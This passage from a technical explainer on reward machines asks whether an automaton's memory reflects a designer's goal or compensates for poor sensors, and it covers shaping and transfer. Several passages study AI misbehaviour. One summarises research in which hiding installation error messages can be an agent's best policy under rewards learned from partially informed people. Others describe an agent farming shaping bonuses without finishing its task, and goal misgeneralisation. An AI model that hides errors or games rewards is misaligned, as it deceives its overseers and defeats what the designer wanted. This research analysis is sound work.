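| empty | no | go straight to the office | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary traces contain only the trips in the first and last rows, where the explanations agree. The experiment needs both middle rows, because the designer might require the visit as well as the coffee, or might accept either. Both middle rows would give 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With the forgetful person in the office, each 1 in the table becomes 0.8, so a few trips of each kind should be enough. If someone writes the colleague's actions into both models, the search in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* can find these experiments automatically.

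However, the colleague may change more than the contents of the tray. If the designer wants hot coffee and the added cup is cold, the robot earns nothing in the second row, so the reward seems to depend on the visit. The person in the office might also react to seeing the colleague interfere. In a better design, the colleague would stop the robot on every trip, out of sight of the office, and swap its cup for a fresh one, full or empty as the plan requires.

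A coin toss should decide which trips get which cup. Otherwise, the colleague might mostly help when the office is quiet, which may also be when the person there is least likely to forget the button. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs partially observable environments that generate the same recorded data but respond differently when someone intervenes. Old records of trips on which a colleague happened to help therefore can't replace the experiment.

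*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how such records can mislead. A light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60% of the time. Suppose the records come from someone who can see the light's colour and presses A 90% of the time on red and 40% on green. In these records, the door opens after 77% of presses of A and 80% of presses of B, so B looks better.

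The records still limit how often each button can work. In 54% of them, the person pressed A and the door opened, so A must work at least 54% of the time. In another 30%, the person pressed B, and nobody knows whether A would have opened the door, so the upper limit for A is 84%. The limits for B are 24% and 94%. Suppose the colour-blind person then tries each button ten times and the door opens five times for each. The trials alone give an estimate of 50% for both buttons, but the limits raise the estimate for A to 54% and leave B at 50%, so A is the better choice.

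Gasse and colleagues tested a method that combines the two kinds of data on the door and tiger problems, with 512 recorded samples in each. It learned from fewer trials than either a method that ignored the records or one that treated them as trials. But the researchers varied the agent's actions rather than the hidden state, and they counted the reward as part of the observation, so the experiments do not test whether a reward depends on a hidden fact or on a record of the past.

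### Reading the reward code

If a program computes the reward, someone can look up which variables it uses. The coffee explanation predicts that the program reads a sensor in the tray, and the visit explanation predicts a flag that switches on when the robot reaches the coffee machine. Reading a short program is much quicker than running trials.

Variable names can mislead. In the simulated office, a variable called "has_coffee" may become true whenever the robot enters a certain square, so any rule about coffee is a rule about entering that square. The reader therefore has to check what changes each variable.

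A written task description may also leave the question open. "Fetch coffee from the machine and take it to the office" mentions both the coffee and the visit to the machine, but not which matters if one happens without the other. Sometimes there is neither code nor a precise description. Early and colleagues' use cases include tasks in which a person can recognise that a step is complete but cannot define what completes it.

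Some methods query the implemented reward while learning an automaton. The experiments in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) do this, so they do not show whether the automaton's memory comes from subtasks or from missing features. In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the learner cannot directly query the reward for a sequence of labels. It has to train an agent to produce that sequence in the environment, so it could find out about a cup from a colleague only if the environment included one.

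### Asking the designer

A designer can judge situations that the robot never encounters. Suppose someone describes to the designer two histories that end in the same full state, with the robot at the office door, a full cup on its tray and the same battery charge. The robot has been to the coffee machine in only one of them. A designer who just wants coffee should value the robot's next step, into the office, equally in both histories, but one who cares about the visit should not. A second pair of histories, both ending with an empty tray, covers the other half of the table.

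When asked to compare histories, the designer may judge each whole trip instead of the next step, and prefer the shorter trip or the one in which the robot broke no decorations. The questioner can avoid this by taking one history at a time and asking whether the robot should now enter the office or do something else, such as recharge for ten minutes. If the answer changes with the history, the designer's values depend on the past. The same answer each time may only mean that one option is much better than the other, so the questioner should try several alternatives.

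*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses the term "Markov preference" for the assumption that such choices don't depend on history. The assumption can fail even if nobody cares about past events, because a goal may combine objectives with different time preferences. Suppose the robot has two owners whose wishes count equally at the start, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per step. After ten steps, the first owner's rewards weigh 39% as much as the second's, so the best action in the same state may depend on how long the robot has been running.

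People may judge behaviour by something other than total reward, but comparing complete histories with the same start and end states can avoid this difficulty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites research by Knox and colleagues in which differences in regret predicted people's choices between short clips of behaviour better than differences in total reward did. Regret measures how far the actions fell short of the best available. If the environment has no randomness, both measures rank complete histories with the same start and end states in the same order.

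The designer may also overlook the detail that matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that people teaching a robot have limited attention. Their method aims its comparison questions at the features the person's earlier teaching left uncertain, and explains which features to look at. In simulation, the targeting did up to 30.8% better than a standard method with few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward and made the other more effective. For the coffee robot, an explanation could point out that both trays are full and only one robot has been to the machine. But it might also lead the designer to think that this difference should matter.

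Asking for reasons could also help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects people's reasons along with their comparisons. But the reward it learns depends only on the current state and action, so it could not represent a wish about past visits unless someone added those visits to the state.

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, show how to build a whole reward machine mostly from comparisons. Their method asks a teacher which of two label sequences ends with the higher reward, regardless of the total. It represents each unknown reward by a symbol, merges the symbols for sequences the teacher ranks as equal, and adds a machine state when two sequences that looked alike turn out to have different continuations. It then proposes a machine. If the machine is wrong, the teacher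 gives a sequence on which it fails and the correct reward.

If the true machine has *n* states and there are *k* possible rewards, the method needs at most *n* + *k* − 1 proposals. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks from the simulated office and a crafting game, with 100 runs for each. The method always found the right machine when the teacher checked proposals exactly. With a teacher that checked only random samples, its chance of success approached 1 as the samples grew.

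The teachers were programs that answered consistently from known reward machines, so the experiments did not involve anyone's intent. With a human designer, the method could separate the coffee and visit explanations if it had separate labels for being at the coffee machine and having a cup on the tray, but not if it had only the single label "coffee".

An active method by Shehab and colleagues looks for pairs of histories that end in the same environment state, favoring pairs that about half of the remaining candidate machines place in the same machine state. It then checks whether the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories. In the patrol task, it narrowed 1,152 candidates to the true machine and its renamed copies in 96.6% of trials, while randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates. However, the method tests how the demonstrator acts, not what a designer values.

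The closest theory comes from *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies decision makers whose tastes change with their past, as when they form habits. It gives conditions under which a summary smaller than the whole history captures their preferences. Under further assumptions, this summary splits into a belief part and a taste part, much like the split between compensating memory and history-dependent intent. But the theory starts from the decision maker's preferences, which traces of the coffee robot do not reveal.

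A designer's answers may also depend on the designer's own state. Kausik and colleagues cite evidence from neuroscience that partly hidden internal states affect how people respond to what they see. Repeating the questions in a different order would help show whether an answer changed because of the robot's history or the designer's mood.

### When the designer cannot see the coffee

The experiment with the colleague reveals what the program rewards, which may differ from what the designer wants. Suppose the designer wants coffee but, like the robot, has no way to sense it. Knowing that the machine fills the cup nine times out of ten, the designer writes a rule that rewards reaching the office after a visit to the machine:

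| Tray on arrival | Machine visited? | Reward from the rule | Value the designer expects, knowing only the route | Value to the designer, knowing what is in the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| full | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| empty | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| empty | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The visit explanation matches the rewards in every row and correctly describes the program, but the designer wants what the last column describes. The rule's memory makes up for what the designer cannot see, and it is not part of the goal under the criterion that holds the full state fixed. Adding a scale under the tray would not remove this memory from the learned automaton, because the program would still reward visits. Someone who relied on that test would therefore wrongly conclude that the designer's goal depends on history.

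Questions to the designer can reveal the difference only if they mention what is in the tray. A designer who knows only the route will prefer the same trips as the rule. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what can be learned from people in this position. In their model, a person sees a sequence of observations **o** and has a belief *B*(**s** | **o**) about the sequence of states **s** behind it. If *G*(**s**) is the return, or total reward, of those states, the person values the run at

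Σ_**s** *B*(**s** | **o**) *G*(**s**)

The more this average for one run exceeds the average for another, the more likely the person is to prefer that run. The reward in each state does not depend on the past, but the person may use earlier observations to judge what state the world is in now. Their ratings can then depend on history, as they do for the designer who knows only the route.

Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not determine *G*. The comparisons cannot rule out adding a constant to *G*. They also cannot rule out any change to *G* that comes from changing the state rewards and averages to zero, under the person's beliefs, for every observation sequence. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors, so the comparisons determine only the average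 value of the two outcomes. Hiding errors is the best policy under some rewards that fit all the comparisons.

The coffee designer's answers are ambiguous in a similar way. An expected value of 0.9 for trips past the machine fits both a designer who values coffee at 1 and one who values the visit itself at 0.9. Lang and colleagues exclude the second designer by assuming that people value only states. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) represents each run as a sequence of beliefs and actions, which also seems to leave no separate way to represent a wish about past events.

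A system can still learn better from people when it accounts for what they believe. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases based on two installation tasks. The standard method, which assumes that the person sees everything, never found the best policy. A method that used the person's true beliefs found it in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the answers had left the return ambiguous. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an evaluator who misses a security flaw in some code, so the evaluator's feedback fits a return function that rewards such flaws. A learner that knows how the evaluator misreads the code can sometimes recover the right return function.

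For the coffee robot, it is simpler to tell the designer what was in the tray and compare the answers with the results of the experiment. If the program rewards visits but the informed designer values only coffee, the rule is a stand-in for a missing sensor. If the informed designer also values the visit when the tray's contents are held fixed, the memory is part of the goal. Describing the full state of every trip could take a lot of effort, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few fully informed evaluations with many that take less effort. Here, the designer needs the extra information mainly for trips with a visit but no coffee and trips with coffee but no visit.

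## What goes wrong when compensating memory is read as a human goal?

Mistaking compensating memory for a goal does no harm as long as nothing else changes. The proof by Toro Icarte and colleagues that a perfect machine supports an optimal policy does not depend on why the machine needs memory. An engineer who thinks the cookie domain's designer wants the blue room checked will train the same agent as one who knows that the designer only wants cookies eaten.

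Mistaking compensating memory for a human goal does harm only if the sensors or surroundings change, or if someone puts the learned automaton to further use, such as giving bonus rewards based on it or showing it to people. For the mistake to harm the agent's behaviour, the designer's own rewards must also be gone or outweighed, because an agent that keeps learning from those rewards alone can eventually correct it.

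### Bonuses for reaching a machine state

Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so researchers often add smaller rewards along the way (reward shaping). An automaton seems to supply the steps to reward. Parac and colleagues describe a machine state as encoding "how far the agent has advanced toward the goal". *RLAF* (2025) treats its automaton's transitions as completed subgoals and gives the agent a small positive reward for them. *LANTERN* (Alinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that add a reward for each automaton transition, based on how valuable that transition was in an earlier task.

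Bonuses for the machine's steps are reasonable if the designer wants each step or the agent can't avoid it. A step that only made up for poor sensors may be neither wanted nor unavoidable once the sensors improve. For example, the three-state machine for the cookie domain moves to its third state when the agent finds the blue room empty. An engineer might read that move as a subgoal and add a bonus of 0.5 for it. With the old sensors, the agent would have checked the blue room anyway.

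Then someone installs a camera that shows the agent both rooms from the hallway. The agent has pressed the button and can see the cookie in the green room, six steps away. It could instead check the blue room at step 4 and reach the cookie at step 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their experiments, the two routes are worth:

- straight to the cookie: 0.9⁶ = 0.53
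- blue room first: 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9¹² = 0.33 + 0.28 = 0.61

The agent therefore takes the detour and eats the designer's cookie six steps late. Any bonus above about 0.38 would have the same effect. A much larger bonus could be worse, because pressing the button again replaces the cookie. The agent could go back and forth between the button and an empty blue room, collecting bonuses and never eating a cookie.

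### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and at every step it adds

*γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward, where *γ* is the discount factor. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) credits Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Their theorem concerns the states of a Markov decision process, but it also covers potentials for machine states. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, once the machine state is part of the agent's state, the potential is just a fixed function of that larger state.

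The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run of *T* steps:

Σₜ *γ*ᵗ [*γ*Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)] = *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each potential in the middle of the run is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the terms from the start and end of the run remain. The end term shrinks to zero over a long run, and the start term is the same for every policy. The same cancellation makes rewards ambiguous in inverse reinforcement learning.

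In the cookie example, a potential of 0.556 for the third machine state and zero for the others gives the agent the same 0.5 when it finds the blue room empty. But the agent then loses 0.056 on each of the next seven steps and 0.556 when it eats the cookie and leaves that state. After discounting, the gain of 0.328 equals the total loss, which is 0.171 over the seven steps plus 0.157 on leaving the state.

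| Value of each route to the agent | Straight to the cookie | Blue room first |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie only | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Cookie and ordinary bonus | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Cookie and potential-based shaping | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The cancellation holds only under certain conditions. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) proves its version of the theorem for machines whose goal states all have the same potential. If runs end at a goal state, the safest potential for those states is zero, because any other value leaves a remainder that depends on how soon the agent finishes.

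The discount factor used in the shaping rewards must also match the agent's. If the engineer kept the shaping rewards above but raised the agent's discount factor to 0.99, the rewards for the detour would add up to −0.37 instead of zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result, that if a method can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, the reward it learns is not guaranteed to lead to the right policy under a different discount factor.

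The theorem also covers only which policies are best, and an algorithm may fail to find them. *RECREG* (2026) trained agents under safety rules and tried potentials based on automaton states. In one experiment, the potentials made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. In another, learning collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

Potentials computed from the automaton alone can misjudge how hard a step is. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute them by treating the machine as a small decision problem, without using the environment. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* uses *γ* raised to the number of transitions left before the goal.

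Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2023), in *Automaton Distillation*, built a task called Diamond Mine in which counting transitions is misleading. The agent has to bring home either one diamond or ten pieces of gold. To mine the diamond it needs a pickaxe, which takes wood and 30 pieces of iron, but the automaton does not count the iron. By the formula above, the potential is 0.9² = 0.81 after the agent collects the wood, but only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 after it collects the first piece of gold. The shaping therefore pushes the agent towards the diamond, although collecting the iron takes a long time. The best policy does not change, but the agent may need longer to find it. Singireddy and colleagues warn that such transfer methods can even be slower than learning without help.

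The paper's own method uses the automaton only for a first guess at the values. The student, an agent learning a new task, starts from the average value that a trained teacher gave each automaton transition. After the student has sampled a transition *n* times, the weight on the teacher's value is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to about 1% after 4,600 samples. The paper proves that a simple version of the algorithm, which stores a value for every state and action, reaches the optimal values once the weight has faded. A mistaken subgoal would then only slow the student down, as long as the student received the designer's rewards.

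### A key for an unlocked door

An engineer may also move a machine to a building without the old obstacles. In the locked-door version of the task by Wu and colleagues, the agent is rewarded for entering the cyan room. The two-state reward machine gives a reward for moving up from the corridor only if the agent has the key.

If the new building has the same layout but no lock, the agent can reach the cyan room in three steps, or in nine if it fetches the key first. To the designer, going straight there is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 and fetching the key first is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39. But if the engineer uses the learned machine to compute the rewards, the agent gets no reward for going straight there, so it fetches a key it doesn't need.

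Wu and colleagues' observation supplement, which moves the memory of the key into the transition machine, does not prevent this, because the reward still does not depend on what happens next. In the old building, moving up from "corridor without key" earned 0 because the door stayed shut. The same move still earns 0 in the new building, although the agent now gets in. A machine learned by Hyde and Santos's method, which uses the next observation, would reward any move from the corridor into the cyan room. Besides classifying the memory correctly, the reward must depend on the outcome the designer wants if it is to carry over.

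The separation is more useful in the original task, where the agent has to visit the toilet and then sit on the sofa. The engineer could keep that task's reward machine, which contains nothing about the key, and learn a new transition machine for the unlocked building.

The closest measured case involves a neural network rather than an automaton. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a maze is rewarded for opening chests, each of which requires a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach its inventory, which was displayed as pictures of keys in the corner of the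 screen. The result shows how much a useful step can distort behaviour once an agent pursues it for its own sake, although nobody in this experiment had misread anything.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze and compares the true goal with one that also rewards collecting keys. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in many layouts, but they differ in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, because an agent that values keys makes long detours for keys it doesn't need. Someone checking a learned machine could likewise test it in situations where the suspicious step is unnecessary.

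Theory offers little support for reusing a reward in a new environment if it was inferred indirectly, for instance from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers data that determine only the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes. If enough actions have different effects in the new environment, such data put essentially no constraint on the reward there. Recorded rewards are more informative but leave a similar gap. No trace from the locked building includes an agent entering without the key, so the value of doing so has to be assumed.

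### What transfer experiments have tested

Researchers have moved automata between environments with some success, but in easier conditions. In *FORM*, Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) learned a reward machine for visiting every yellow checkpoint on a grid and then going to a goal square. Its transitions can refer to "all yellow checkpoints" instead of naming each one, so the same machine applies when the number of checkpoints changes. They kept the policy for reaching the goal square and retrained the one for visiting checkpoints.

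| Study | Source of the automaton | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardon and colleagues | learned from traces | from two yellow checkpoints to four and six | much faster learning than from scratch |
| Singireddy and colleagues | written in temporal logic | from 7 by 7 grids to 10 by 10 grids and continuous spaces | faster learning than the methods compared |
| Alinejad and colleagues | written by a language model | from small tasks to larger ones with different goals | final reward 38% and 32% higher than without transfer |

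None of these studies gave the agent better sensors for the same task or removed an obstacle that had made a step necessary. In the first two, the goal also stayed essentially the same. The studies show that an automaton can speed up learning when its steps still matter, which is not the case in the unlocked building.

To handle old tasks that fit the new one badly, Alinejad and colleagues compare written descriptions of the automaton states and aim to rely less on the old tasks where the descriptions differ. This improved results by 18% in one task, averaged over five runs. However, their printed formula relies more on the old tasks when the descriptions differ. With their settings and stable learning, it gives the old tasks a weight of about 24% when the descriptions match perfectly and 97% when they have nothing in common. Unless the formula is misprinted, their explanation for the improvement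 can't be right.

### Telling people what they asked for

Hyde and Santos recommend small machines partly because people can interpret them. Problems arise when someone presents such a machine to the designer as a record of what the designer wants.

Even handwritten automata can mix the designer's goals with facts about the environment. Singireddy and colleagues use a game called Dungeon Quest, in which the agent has to defeat a dragon. Their formula for the objective has four parts: defeat the dragon, don't get the sword before the key, don't defeat the dragon before getting the sword, and don't defeat it before getting the shield. Only the first needs to be a goal. The other three repeat the rules of the game, in which the key opens the chest that holds the sword, and the agent needs the sword and shield to defeat the dragon. The automaton for the whole formula has seven states, whereas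 two would be enough for "defeat the dragon". In a dungeon where the sword lay on the floor, an agent that picked it up before finding a key would fail this objective, even if it went on to defeat the dragon.

Alinejad and colleagues give an example of an automaton that adds an order to a request. The request is to collect a key and a shield, then open a chest for a sword, then defeat a dragon. The language model's automaton has a single path, with the key before the shield, although the request doesn't clearly specify that order. This did no harm in their experiments because the order was part of the task, but a person who had no preference would see a requirement they never made.

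The designer may find this mistake hard to notice in a learned machine. Suppose the cookie domain is a real office, and someone who works in the blue room complains that the robot keeps looking in. The manager opens the diagram of the three-state machine, whose states are "press button", "check blue room" and "go to green room", and concludes that whoever ordered the cookies also ordered the checks. The person who ordered them might agree, because the diagram matches everything the robot did. If the manager then copies the diagram into the instructions for a new robot with a camera, that robot will keep checking the blue room even though it has no need to.

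Different state names would make this misreading less likely. "Cookie in an unknown room" and "cookie in the green room" describe the same memory as "check blue room" and "go to green room", but they don't sound like orders. However, whoever chooses the names must first know what the memory is for, and may not be able to tell from the traces.

### A required inspection that disappears

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real requirement as a workaround for poor sensors. For example, the manager of the robot on squares A, B and C wants it to inspect A before it goes to C, and the inspection leaves no physical trace. An engineer sees the two-state machine and assumes that driving over A switches on a parts dispenser at C. The engineer adds a sensor for the dispenser, finds that the dispenser is always on, and replaces the machine with a rule that rewards the robot for reaching C whenever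 the dispenser is on.

The robot starts at B. If it goes to A first, it reaches C at step 3 and earns a discounted reward of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If it goes straight to C, it arrives at step 1 and earns 0.9. The better-equipped robot therefore skips the inspection, and because its score goes up under the engineer's rule, the mistake looks like an improvement. If the manager were still giving the rewards, the first run without an inspection would earn nothing, which would expose the mistake.

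Observation supplement could lead an engineer into the same error if the designer of the locked-door task wants the agent to fetch the key so that it signs the register. The transition machine holds the memory of the key, and an engineer who thinks this machine only describes the building might leave the door open and train the agent to go straight in. The agent would then stop signing the register.

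An engineer who can't find out what the manager wants still has to decide whether to keep the visit to A. Keeping it gives the manager 0.73 whether or not the inspection matters. If a run without a required inspection is worthless, dropping the visit gives 0.9 when the inspection doesn't matter and 0 when it does. If the manager wants the inspection with probability *p*, dropping the visit is better only if 0.9 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.73, so *p* must be below 19%. For the detour to the blue room, which delays the cookie by six steps, the same calculation gives a threshold of 47%. If a missed inspection could cause damage, the engineer would need to be more certain that the manager doesn't want it before dropping the visit.
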